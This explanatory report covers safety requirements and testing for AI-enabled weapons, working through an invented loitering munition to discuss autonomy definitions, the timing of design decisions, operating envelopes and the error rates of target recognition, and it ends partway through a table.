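# Safety requirements and testing for military AI, from early design to fielding

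## What has to be tested, and the stages from first design to fielding

Safety testing of military AI checks, before troops depend on a weapon, whether it will attack the targets they intend and leave everyone else alone. Computers have guided missiles for decades, but weapons whose software also finds, recognises or picks the target are harder cases, because an error there can kill people nobody meant to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, traces these weapons back to the Israeli Harpy, a drone of the early 1990s that could detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself. A recent example is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Loitering munitions are small aircraft with warheads that circle over an area until they have a target, and the V2U can reportedly use AI to pick and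 attack targets with its radio link cut.

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the new title of the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether an update has gone out, so the 2023 wording is the one to work from.

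Many other governments have endorsed a looser 2023 declaration that calls for rigorous testing of military AI throughout its life. The declaration has 58 endorsing states, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Russia, China and India have not endorsed the declaration.

### An invented munition

The terms are easier to follow with a weapon in view, so take an invented one. An operator marks a box of 5 km by 5 km on a map and launches a loitering munition. For up to 20 minutes it searches the box, and if it finds a tracked armoured vehicle it dives and explodes, with no further human input. Five of its parts matter for safety:

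- The sensor is a pair of cameras, one for daylight and one for infrared.
- The recognition model is a neural network, a kind of software whose behaviour comes from examples. For each object in view it puts out a label and a confidence score.
- The engagement logic is a set of rules that programmers wrote by hand. It starts an attack only if the score is high enough, the object is inside the box, time remains and no abort signal has arrived.
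- The abort link is a radio channel through which the operator can call off an attack.
- The operator display shows the box, the munition's position and status, and the objects that the model has labelled.

The box covers 25 square kilometres, so the munition must scan 1.25 square kilometres a minute to search all of it once in 20 minutes. During that time, what the operator knew about the box at launch goes out of date. An ambulance that was far away at launch can be in the middle of the box 15 minutes later.

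### Autonomous or semi-autonomous

The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can still use AI to find, track, identify and rank objects, time the shot, and steer the weapon in its last seconds of flight, as long as a person decides which targets to engage.

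Whether the invented munition is autonomous depends on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank is not. "Tracked armoured vehicles" is a class, so the munition is autonomous, because the operator chooses a place, a period and a type, and the software selects the vehicle. It may also be "operator-supervised", a subset of autonomous weapons, if the abort link lets the operator step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. Because it searches for targets rather than defending a base or a vehicle, it would need senior review, the approval by high officials that US policy requires for certain autonomous weapons.

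The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. Just Security describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The same problem would arise if a manufacturer tried to make the invented munition semi-autonomous by having the operator select a formation at launch. Once the tanks had dispersed for 20 minutes, the software would be selecting targets much as before.

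How autonomously a weapon operates depends on its users' choices as well as its engineering. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each attack. For approval purposes, the Department of Defense treats a weapon that can operate in either way as autonomous. It seems sensible for testers to do the same, since somebody may switch on the autonomous mode.

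### AI that proposes targets to people

Some military AI never goes near a warhead. A program at a headquarters might combine sensor feeds and put a list of suggested targets in front of an officer. Inside the munition, a wrong label can lead to a dive within seconds. At the headquarters a wrong suggestion does harm only if someone accepts it, so testers have to study the officer as well as the program, including how often the officer turns down a bad suggestion when time is short. (Tools built on language models bring further problems of their own.)

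Official testing guidance treats the two cases differently. The Department of Defense's guidebook excludes decision aids that advise humans but do not physically act, and Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. As a result, software that points out possible targets to an operator is covered if it belongs to a semi-autonomous weapon, but may not be if it does the same job on a separate server.

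*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes to close the gap by counting the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. For testing purposes, the case for this is good, because a misdirected bomb is just as dangerous when the error starts in the targeting software as when it starts in the bomb.

### Unintended engagement and failure

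The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The obvious example is the munition striking a bulldozer that the model has labeled as a tank. An engagement can also be unintended when the model correctly identifies a tank, because the tank may be a friendly one that has strayed into the target area or an enemy one with refugees walking beside it.

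"Failure" has a broader meaning here than in everyday engineering. It covers any actual or perceived loss of intended function, and any inability to perform as intended or designed. The department's list of causes includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors, poor communications, cyber-attacks, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys and unforeseen situations. Several of these involve no defect in the weapon, and a test programme that looked only for bugs would miss most of the list. For example, if a munition attacks an inflatable decoy tank, that counts as a failure even if every part worked to specification.

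The directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines minimising as bringing unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This trade-off affects settings such as the confidence score that the engagement logic requires. Raising that score will usually make the munition hit fewer wrong objects but miss more tanks. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", so someone has to choose one for each weapon.

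### Four kinds of checking

Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification, and the system built to it, suit the real use. Suppose the specification for the munition requires it to recognise tracked armoured vehicles at a stated rate, and it passes verification. The army plans to use it where both sides drive the same model of tank, or where medics drive tracked armoured ambulances, but the specification doesn't cover whose vehicle it is or what it is for. Validation should catch this omission, which verification can't detect because it only checks the munition against the specification.

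Testers also divide their work by when they do it and who handles the weapon. In developmental testing, while the design is still changing, they look for faults and check whether it meets its requirements, often under controlled conditions such as one parked tank, clear weather, and a fixed approach angle. In operational testing, before or around fielding, ordinary users use a production-like system in realistic conditions. For the munition, that would mean regular soldiers at the display, smoke over the box, and an opposing force with camouflage nets and jammers.

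In either kind of test, testers need separate results for the AI and for the whole weapon. The Department of Defense's guidebook compares AI to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem and then keep evaluating in flight tests of the whole aircraft. Testers measure the recognition model's performance by the share of tanks it labels correctly, and the weapon's effectiveness by how often a launch destroys an enemy vehicle and hits nothing else. The weapon's effectiveness depends on all five parts and the operator.

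### Why learned software is harder to test

Engineers write the rules that a conventional fuse or autopilot follows. A fuse, for example, fires below a set height. An autopilot follows equations of motion that also predict how it will behave at speeds between those already flown, so a modest number of well-chosen tests can support claims about everything in between. A recognition model learns to label tanks through training, which adjusts its many internal numbers until its labels match those on a large set of example pictures. Anything that happened to appear with tanks in those pictures, such as churned mud, can help trigger the label "tank", and engineers can seldom tell whether this has happened by reading the numbers. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls such components black boxes and lists their unknown performance in untested scenarios among the field's main difficulties.

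There is no accepted theory that predicts results between test points, as the equations do for the autopilot. If the model recognises a tank in sunshine at 500 metres and again at 1,500 metres, it will probably do so at 1,000. But if there is snow on the hull, or a net over half of it, the model has to be tested again. The model also keeps changing. The guidebook calls for developers to deliver small, frequent software updates, with automated tests at each step, and the directive requires testers to confirm that they can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Frequent updates are useful because enemies change their camouflage and tactics. But retraining can shift the model's behaviour on old pictures as well as new ones, so test results for last month's model are only indirect evidence about this month's.

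### From concept to fielding, and afterwards

A weapon starts as a concept of what the army needs, and where and against whom it intends to use the weapon. Under US policy, testers should be involved while officials write the requirements, to make sure that each important one is measurable, testable and achievable. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, testers have often played a minimal part at this stage for traditional systems, but early involvement is far more important for autonomous systems because designers have to build in the means of testing them. For example, if the munition doesn't record the label and score it gives each object, nobody will be able to work out after a trial why it dived.

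The next stage is early technology work, which US acquisition rules call technology maturation and risk reduction. Engineers build prototypes and test the parts that may not work. For the munition, they might train a first recognition model and fly the cameras on an ordinary aircraft to see whether they can pick out a tank at all. A preliminary design review then examines whether the proposed design is coherent and can plausibly meet the requirements.

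Formal development begins after that review or, in the largest programmes, at a decision point called Milestone B. For a weapon like the munition, the first senior review must come before formal development. During this stage, contractors turn the design into a product, and much of the developmental testing takes place. Testers try the model by itself, then the parts together in simulation, then the munition in flight. Operational testing follows, then the second senior review, then fielding.

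The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use by any route, including prototype projects. Providing a weapon for tests, exercises or experiments is not fielding. But an army that sent a dozen munitions to a war for use against the enemy would be fielding them, even if it called them experimental.

The stages are less distinct in a modern programme than they are on paper. Software changes faster than hardware, and the guidebook recommends replacing a strict sequence with a continuum in which early research, contractor tests, developmental tests and operational tests overlap. Users can then report problems while changes are still easy to make. One drawback is more record-keeping, since a trial result means little unless the testers know which version of the model they tested.

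Testing also continues after fielding. After the first operational tests, the Department of Defense requires further checks on any change, to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers look in particular for new operating states. The munition's states might be searching, tracking, diving and breaking off, and a table called a state transition matrix sets out which state can follow which. An update that let the munition go back to searching after an aborted dive would add an entry to that table, which can require new operational tests of the whole system even if the change seems minor. A version that differs substantially from the approved one, for example in its algorithms, targets or surroundings, needs senior review again.

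The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. An army may test a munition in open desert and later launch it over a snow-covered town. The service that owns the weapon therefore has to monitor where and how its troops use it, and test it again when conditions differ too much from those of the original trials.

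## When precautions are most effective

Testers can find a fault in a weapon at any stage, but what an army can do about it depends on when they find it. Engineers can change a setting such as the required confidence score in an afternoon, even after fielding. But if a fault found that late is in a lens, a radio or a contract, the army may have to choose between an expensive redesign and accepting the fault.

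Many engineers say that early fixes are 10, 50 or even 100 times cheaper than late ones. The evidence for those multiples is fairly old and limited, and very little of it comes from weapons programs. It helps to look first at which choices are hard to reverse, and why.

### What early design locks in

Seven early choices largely settle how safe the invented munition can be:

- The cameras limit what the model can see. Suppose the image is 2,000 pixels wide and covers a strip of ground 500 metres across. A 7-metre tank is then 28 pixels long, and the munition must fly 50 km to search the whole box, which means 150 km/h for 20 minutes. A lens that halves the strip doubles the tank to 56 pixels, but the munition must then fly twice as fast or search half the box. A later change of camera means new mounts, new flight tests and probably new training pictures, since the model learned from the old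 camera's images.
- The target classes determine which distinctions the model can draw. If "tracked armoured vehicle" is its only military label, a tracked ambulance gets the same label as a tank. To add an ambulance class later, engineers need pictures of ambulances, people to label them and a retrained model, and testers must then check the old classes again.
- The training data determine which conditions the model knows. Engineers who photographed tanks only in summer must wait for snow or rely on synthetic pictures. The contract matters too, because companies may claim that key data are proprietary and refuse to share them with government evaluators, as the Department of Defense warns. An army has the most bargaining power over this before it signs.
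- A two-way link lets the operator see what the munition has found as well as call off the attack. If the designers provided only a receiver for the abort signal, adding the return channel would take a transmitter, an antenna, battery power, radio frequencies and a new display. The engagement logic would also need a pause between choosing a target and diving, or the operator would have no time to react.
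- Event recording is hard to add late because the munition blows itself up. It needs either a hardened recorder or enough radio capacity to send the labels and scores back before impact, and neither is easy to squeeze into a finished airframe.
- Separation of the safety code keeps the rules about the box, the clock and the abort signal apart from the recognition model, so that engineers can update the model without touching those rules. If everything shares the same code, pulling it apart later means rewriting much of the software and repeating its tests.
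- The size of the warhead largely sets how far away a bystander can be and still die. It also sets the weight that the wings and battery must carry. A smaller warhead may not get through a tank's armour, so a late reduction can undo the whole concept, and any new warhead needs its own explosive safety trials.

Hardware is generally harder to change than software, but the training data and the contract can also be very hard to change. The more work depends on a choice, the harder it is to reverse.

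### From the operator to the designer

An operator who fires each shot can make up for some poor early choices. A gunner who sees children beside a tank can hold fire, even if the gun's designers never considered that situation. An autonomous munition has no gunner, so someone has to consider it in advance and put such scenes into the training data, write a rule that breaks off the attack when people are near the target, or forbid launches into places where families live.

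In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense says that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. An autonomous system takes physical action without human control, and sometimes without its user understanding what it is doing. Operators of ordinary weapons spend years learning how to avoid and limit risks. Designers now have to build that knowledge into the machine, which the department calls "a massive, complicated endeavor".

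The shift changes who has to do the safety work. It doesn't settle who should answer for the results, which the department treats as uncertain. The munition's operator still does some of the safety work, such as choosing the box, checking it for civilians before launch and watching for a reason to abort. But the operator can do little after launch if the display lags or a jammer cuts the link.

This changes when precautions are taken. A gunner can decide to hold fire at the last second, using everything the gunner can see, while a designer has to build in a substitute for that decision months or years earlier, without ever having seen the village. According to the department, safety is also harder to achieve when developers add safety monitors after the initial development. Suppose that engineers add a monitor late to stop the munition from leaving its box, and that it has to share the only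 satellite navigation receiver on board. If an enemy feeds that receiver a false position, the monitor will make the same error as the software it is supposed to check. At the concept stage, designers could have made room for a second source of position.

### Where the cost curve comes from

The usual argument for early precautions is that they save money. One wrong sentence in a requirements document can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, dozens of wrong test cases and pages of wrong instructions. If someone notices the error in the first month, they may only have to rewrite the sentence.

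In a 1976 paper and a 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, the American software engineer Barry Boehm charted how the cost of fixing an error rises as a project proceeds. One chart shows the cost of fixing a requirements error rising about 40-fold by acceptance testing. Another shows a rise of about 100-fold before delivery for large projects, and a much smaller rise for small ones. The data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs.

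Other writers have copied the curve ever since. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the citations and found that nearly all led back to Boehm's book or his related work, and that nobody has published the data behind it. They also checked a 2004 report on NASA projects that listed nine sets of figures as studies of what errors cost. Only Boehm's figures came from real projects, and four of the other sets were fictitious examples.

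Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. Developers logged their working time and noted the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers divided the time each review or test took by the number of defects it found. For requirements errors, the median time per defect was 13 minutes in a requirements review, 33 in integration testing (when developers combine their code) and 24 in system testing. The largest increase in the results was threefold, and nearly all the differences were statistically insignificant.

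This is good evidence against a universal law, but it doesn't settle the matter for weapons. All the teams used the same development method, which came from the institute where two of the researchers worked. The data stop at delivery, so they leave out the cost of later repairs. The researchers make no claim about defence projects and accept that early mistakes in a basic architecture, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, may still be too expensive to undo.

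For the munition, the result probably applies to problems such as a fault in the display's map, but it is weak evidence about the cameras or the warhead. Even a half-hour repair to the engagement logic can require weeks of repeated flight trials.

Menzies and colleagues also mention an earlier study of a safety-critical missile defence system with a million lines of code, which is much closer to a weapon. Changes to its design took about twice as much effort as changes during implementation and testing, and the effort needed for fixes rose only slowly during the project. Boehm's explanation was that the developers had concentrated on removing risks from the architecture at the start. If he was right, late fixes took little effort because of that early work, so the result does not count against early precautions.

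### Decisions that affect safety

Safety engineers make a related claim about decisions rather than costs. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Nancy Leveson (2013), a professor of aeronautics at MIT, writes that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions during concept development, requirements and architecture, but she gives no data for the range. In the slides *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) give a figure of 80 percent, which they credit to a 1984 report by Frola and Miller.

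Such decisions are hard to count, since choosing the munition's cameras might be one decision or twenty. The percentage is best read as an experienced engineer's impression, and the seven choices above suggest it is roughly right. But people may not be able to make those decisions well at the concept stage, when they know least about the system.

The nearest evidence on that point comes from *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, which studied two drone programmes at one aerospace company over seven years. Across the drones' 211 system-level requirements, it found 58 cases in which the design missed one. It traced 32 of these to decisions the company made before it froze the concept. More than half of the concept-phase activities produced an error that someone had to deal with later.

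These concept errors took much more work to fix when the company found them later. An error found during detailed design needed about 3 times as much rework as one caught immediately, and an error found during testing needed about 15 times as much. The multiple fell slightly, to 13, for errors found in service, but only because the company usually didn't fix them. Instead, it revised the requirement, accepted the shortfall and changed how people operated the drone.

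The study covers a single company, and its margins of error are wide. It counts activities rather than money, and the faults were problems such as overheating electronics rather than attacks on the wrong target. It is still a better guide to the munition than the software projects, because a drone, like the munition, has an airframe, a battery and sensors that depend on one another.

How much early checking a programme manager should do depends partly on how many times longer a fix takes late than early. Suppose that a design review takes 10 days and has a one in four chance of revealing that a munition has no event recorder, and that adding one at that point takes another 10 days. If adding it late takes 3 times as long, catching the omission early saves 20 days. Given the one in four chance, the review saves an average of 5 days, which is less than the 10 days it takes. If adding the recorder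 late takes 15 times as long, the average saving is 35 days, well above the 10 days spent on the review.

The sum leaves out anyone the munition kills in the meantime. It also assumes that the army will make the late fix, which the drone company mostly did not do. Suppose a trial shows that fragments from the warhead fly further than expected. The army could redesign the warhead, or it could add a line to the manual about keeping the box away from houses. The line in the manual is far cheaper, but safety engineers rank it well below removing the hazard because it relies on a tired soldier remembering it. For a weapon, the risk that the army will settle for the warning seems a stronger reason to act early than the cost curve.

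None of these studies deals with machine learning. Engineers can sometimes retrain a model in days, which favours late fixes. But retraining can also make the model mislabel things it used to label correctly, so even a quick fix may need long tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) treats tests of how people and machines work together as critical to avoiding costly rework.

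### The case for learning in the field

Early precautions can only deal with hazards that somebody foresees, and some hazards arise only when components are combined. In *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, Leveson describes a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The designers had included a software rule that substituted another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software launched a live missile instead. No component had failed, and nobody involved in the flight knew about the rule.

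Evidence from the drone programmes supports the same conclusion. Engineers found 13 of the 58 missed requirements only in the final flight tests, and another 24 only in service.

Enemies create further hazards by hiding their tactics and misleading observers. As the Department of Defense acknowledges, this means there are no realistic data on how they will behave in a future war. Designers can only guess which decoys an enemy will use until soldiers at the front can photograph them.

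In Ukraine, soldiers and manufacturers routinely modify drones that are already in use. Drone units talk directly to the companies that supply them, and workshops near the front swap radios, change frequencies and load new software, often within weeks of a change in Russian jamming. An army that spent those weeks on design reviews might field a drone that no longer worked. Waiting can also lead to deaths. The department gives the example of a system that has not been tested in some conditions and has behaved in unintended ways several times, but could save lives in an operation about to start. The department leaves open whether a commander may ethically use it.

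Fast changes in the field depend on earlier design. A workshop can swap a drone's radio in an hour because its designers chose standard parts that can be separated. If a munition's radio were sealed inside the airframe and its safety rules were built into its recognition model, neither could be changed quickly.

Field learning also needs feedback, which is much better for some faults than for others. A crew knows within minutes when jamming brings down its drone, but when the munition destroys a tractor beyond radio range, the crew may see only that the munition exploded, and may count the tractor as a tank. Anyone who knows it was a tractor is dead or on the other side of the front. Without an event record, which the designers had to plan for at the start, the army could repeat the mistake for months.

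Field changes can create hazards. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, Leveson argues that safe designs often become unsafe when later changes break the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. Suppose a unit fits a larger battery so that the munition can search for 40 minutes instead of 20. The munition will find more tanks, but its designers assumed that the operator's information about the search box would never be more than 20 minutes old. A column of refugees could walk into the box in the extra time. If nobody wrote the assumption down, the unit has no way of knowing that the change broke it and no reason to ask for new tests.

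The American military has tried learning from accidents before. When engineers developed the first intercontinental missiles in the 1950s, each looked after one part, and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. According to Leveson, 4 of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to problems in design, operations and management. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon with a formal safety programme in its contract. The Department of Defense still lists "fly-fix-fly", or dealing with safety failures only after they happen, among the practices that make autonomous systems harder to keep safe.

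Fast changes in the field therefore suit faults that crews can see and that mainly harm the mission, such as a jammed radio, but relying on them is a poor way to find out whom the munition kills by mistake. The table divides the precautions for the munition accordingly.

| Stage | Precautions | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | List what the munition must never attack. Choose the cameras, warhead and link together. Reserve space and radio capacity for event records. Write access to data into the contract. | The airframe, the training pictures and the price all build on these choices. |
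| Design review | Check that the safety code is separate and that its monitor has its own source of position. Look for harmful interactions between parts that each work correctly. Write down the assumptions about time, place and people. | Engineers can still change drawings and code without scrapping finished hardware. |
| Before fielding | Fly the whole weapon with ordinary soldiers, jammers, decoys and vehicles that it should leave alone. Settle the confidence score and the limits on where and when troops may use it. | The finished weapon and its users come together for the first time, and nobody outside the test range is yet at risk. |
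| After fielding | Collect the record of every launch. Update the model and radio as the enemy adapts. Compare each change with the written assumptions, and stop using the weapon where they no longer hold. | Enemy reactions and unfamiliar surroundings appear only in use. |

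## Writing safety requirements that can be tested

An army usually starts with an intention, such as "attack only tanks" ("tank" here means any enemy tracked armoured fighting vehicle). Testers cannot pass or fail a munition on that sentence, because it doesn't say where or for how long the munition may operate, or how many mistakes are too many. The Department of Defense notes in its September 2025 guidebook that plans for conventional weapons can leave such details unstated because people infer them. But the designers and testers of an autonomous weapon need them in writing.

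The department illustrates the difficulty with a robot arm that must pick up a tool without touching anything else. Engineers who don't specialise in autonomy tend to write too much or too little. Some write rules that conflict, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", or list the objects the arm must not touch, though such a list can never be complete. Others decide the behaviour is too vague to test and delete everything except the general aim, which leaves the designer with little to work from.

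The department advises requirement writers to say what the system should do rather than how, to ask for the minimum capability the mission needs, and to use measurable goals where they can. They should also record their assumptions and check the requirements for conflicts. The munition's requirements should begin with the conditions in which the others apply.

### The operating envelope

An operating envelope states the places, times, weather, targets and enemy actions for which engineers design and test a system. Makers of self-driving vehicles call it the operational design domain. "Recognises 90% of tanks" means little until somebody says whether fog counts. An envelope for the munition might read:

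- Places: open farmland without snow, and no more than 10 buildings in any square kilometre.
- Times: day or night, except the half hour on either side of sunrise and sunset, when a vehicle and the ground can look equally warm to an infrared camera.
- Weather: visibility of at least 3 km, and cloud no lower than the munition's flying height.
- Targets: tanks, parked or moving, with at least half the hull in view.
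- Other vehicles: about 60 in the box for every 4 tanks, mostly cars, lorries and tractors.
- Enemy actions: camouflage nets, inflatable decoys, and jamming of the abort link and of satellite navigation.

Either the operator or the munition has to check each condition. The operator can count buildings on a map before launch, but only the munition can detect fog that rolls in ten minutes later. If it can't detect fog, the requirement has to allow for fog some other way, for example by requiring a forecast that covers the whole flight.

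The line about other vehicles is easy to leave out, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why it matters, using the example of a program that tells cats from dogs. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its seller has promised 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% and passes the program, while a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86% and fails it. Both tested correctly, but they got different results because nobody had specified the mix of cats and dogs. At the German ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the program's accuracy is 90.7%.

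Wiesbrock's remedy is to divide the domain into classes, estimate how often each occurs, and draw test cases in those proportions. Engineers keep splitting the classes until the failure rate is about the same everywhere within each class. For the munition, they might split "tank" into tanks in sunshine, under nets and behind trees.

The method suits railways, Wiesbrock's main example, better than it suits war. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) consider a similar transfer from driving to AI agents in military headquarters. They argue that engineers can list road types, speeds and weather in advance, but that a contested space with an active enemy is hard to describe that way. They still see value in declaring an envelope, because testers can then sample it systematically and report how much of it they have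 covered.

The same objection applies to the munition. Unlike the weather, the vehicle mix is something an enemy can change, for example by parking a hundred tractors around four tanks. It therefore seems safer to set a limit on the mix than to predict it, and to require the munition to perform at the worst mix the envelope allows.

An army can also start with a narrow envelope, such as daylight over empty farmland, and widen it later. The Department of Defense compares this to certifying soldiers for harder tasks as their training proceeds. But a commander with the munition in stock and tanks approaching at dusk will be tempted to use it outside that envelope.

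### Permitted targets and everything else

The list of permitted targets should be short, and the munition must not attack anything that is not on it. This avoids the gap in the robot arm's list of forbidden objects. But testers can't show the camera every other object, so they need a second list of objects to test that the munition must not attack, such as tracked ambulances, bulldozers, combine harvesters, buses and friendly tanks. The munition must also not attack objects that are on neither list.

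Writing the second list early gives the army time to choose a different lens if the design can't satisfy the list. Each pixel of the munition's image covers 25 centimetres of ground, so a red cross one metre wide is 4 pixels across. At that resolution, an ambulance built on the hull of a troop carrier may look just like the troop carrier.

No lens can distinguish a friendly tank from an enemy tank of the same model, so the requirement has to apply to the people who use the munition. It could, for instance, ban launches when friendly vehicles are within 3 km of the box. American policy allows for this, because the Department of Defense's directive requires officials to verify before formal development that the design and the plan for using it, taken together, account for risks to non-targets. But a launch rule works only if someone knows where the friendly tanks are.

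### Limits of time and area

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the period and area the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A tester would have several questions about the munition's limits of 5 km by 5 km and 20 minutes, even though they look precise.

One question is whether the boundary applies to the munition, the target or the explosion. The explosion kills people, so the requirement should say that every impact must fall inside the box. If the munition's estimate of a target's position can be wrong by 100 metres, the engagement logic has to shrink a 5 km by 5 km box to 4.8 km by 4.8 km, about 8% less area. A target near the edge may also leave the box before impact, since a tank at 40 km/h covers about 170 metres during a 15-second dive.

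The time limit raises similar problems. To complete an attack within 20 minutes, the munition must begin a 15-second dive by 19 minutes and 45 seconds. The requirement must also state when the clock starts. If it starts when the munition reaches the box, and the flight there takes five minutes, the operator's information will be 25 minutes old when the limit expires, rather than the 20 the designers assumed.

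### When the munition can't stay within its limits

The operator can respond only if the link is working and there is enough time, so the requirement has to specify what the munition should do if no answer arrives. A cautious version would be: "If the operator does not approve within 10 seconds, the munition shall end the engagement."

The requirement should also define what it means to end an engagement, since the munition is still in the air with a live warhead. For example, the munition could disarm its fuse and fly to an empty field that the operator picked before launch. Late in a dive it may be too low to pull up, so the requirement should state the latest point at which an abort must work, such as 3 seconds before impact.

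The hardest case is a jammed abort link. The engagement logic allows an attack if no abort signal has arrived, and a good jammer will block that signal. Suppose one team writes "the munition shall attack tanks while the enemy jams its radio" and another writes "the operator shall be able to stop any attack". Each requirement is reasonable, but the munition can't satisfy both when its abort link is down. The requirements for the arm that must grasp a tool without touching objects conflict in the same way.

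The army has to choose what the munition does when it loses its link. If it carries on, nobody can stop it from attacking a school bus, but if it breaks off, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the link with a cheap transmitter. Department policy permits either, because it doesn't require every autonomous weapon to have an operator who can intervene. A compromise would be to let the munition attack without a link for the first five minutes after launch, while the operator's knowledge of the box is still fresh, and to make it break off after that.

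### Error rates and the mix of vehicles

The box, the clock and the abort signal depend largely on rules that programmers wrote by hand. If the munition starts a dive after its time limit, engineers can look for the faulty line of code and fix it, so it is reasonable to require that this never happen. The recognition model is learned, and Wiesbrock argues that a learned system will always make some errors and that a single error doesn't show that the system is defective. A requirement for the recognition model therefore has to set an acceptable error rate.

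Recall is the share of real tanks that the model recognises, and precision is the share of its "tank" labels that are right. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) recommends precision where a false alarm does particularly severe harm, and recall where it is important not to miss anything. Precision is the main safety measure for the munition because its false alarms can kill bystanders.

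Precision depends on what is in the box as well as on the model. Call it a nomination when the model labels a vehicle a tank with a score high enough for an attack. Suppose that the box holds *T* tanks and *N* other vehicles, and that the model nominates a share *r* of the tanks and a share *q* of the others. Over many searches, the share of nominations that are wrong is

$$\frac{qN}{rT+qN}$$

This is a form of Bayes' rule, and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same rule to people a surveillance system flags as suspects.

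Suppose a model recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for tanks. In a box with 4 tanks and 60 other vehicles, it nominates 3.6 tanks and 1.2 other vehicles on average, so 25% of its nominations are wrong, even though it labels 97.5% of the vehicles correctly. In a box with 1 tank and 200 other vehicles, its accuracy rises to 98%, but about 82% of its nominations are wrong. The munition would meet a contract requirement of only "97% accuracy" in both boxes.

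If the army will accept only 1% wrong nominations, the first box must have 99 correct nominations for each wrong one. With 3.6 correct nominations per search, that allows 0.036 wrong ones across 60 vehicles. The mistake rate must therefore be about 6 in 10,000, about 33 times lower than 2%, and testers will need thousands of vehicle sightings to show it. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) calculates the allowable false-positive rate in the same way for software that looks for damaged buildings. If 5% of the buildings in a city are damaged, 90% precision requires a false-positive rate below 0.58%, even when the software finds every damaged building.

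| Tanks | Other vehicles | Mistake rate | Tanks nominated | Others nominated | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 2% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 1 | 200 | 2% | 0.9 | 4.0 | 82% |
| 4 | 60 | 0.06% | 3.6 | 0.036 | 1% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.06% | 0.9 | 0.12 | 12% |

In the last row, the munition meets its requirement, but troops use it outside its envelope. The software is unchanged, but 12% of its nominations are now wrong. To bring that share back to 1%, the mistake rate would have to fall to about 1 in 22,000.

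Raising the required confidence score lowers recall as well as the mistake rate. If recall drops to 60%, the model nominates 2.4 tanks in the first box, and the mistake rate has to be about 4 in 10,000 to keep wrong nominations at 1%. The requirement should therefore set recall and the mistake rate together.

The requirement also has to state the unit for the error rate. The model may examine a tractor 50 times while it is in view. If each look had an independent 2% chance of error, the model would nominate about 64% of tractors at least once. The true figure would be lower because successive pictures look alike. The unit that matches the calculation is "per vehicle per search".

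A limit on the share of nominations that are wrong doesn't help when the box has no tanks in it, because every nomination is then wrong. If the box holds 60 other vehicles and the model mistakes 2% of such vehicles for tanks, it would nominate at least one of them in about 70% of searches, assuming its errors are independent. With a mistake rate of 6 in 10,000, that would fall to under 4%. Tanks can leave the box before the munition arrives, so the army also needs a limit on wrong attacks per launch.

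Averages can hide a dangerous pattern too. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 of the other vehicles is a tracked ambulance and the model nominates every one. This adds only 5 in 10,000 to the mistake rate, so the model could still pass. The requirement therefore needs a separate limit for mistakes on ambulances, even if they are rare.

### A test for each requirement

In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense says that for AI, testers must check that the tests are feasible and affordable, as well as possible in principle. Naming the test next to the requirement brings the cost into view before anyone signs a contract. For the munition, the list might begin like this:

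| Requirement | Test | Result that fails |
|---|---|---|
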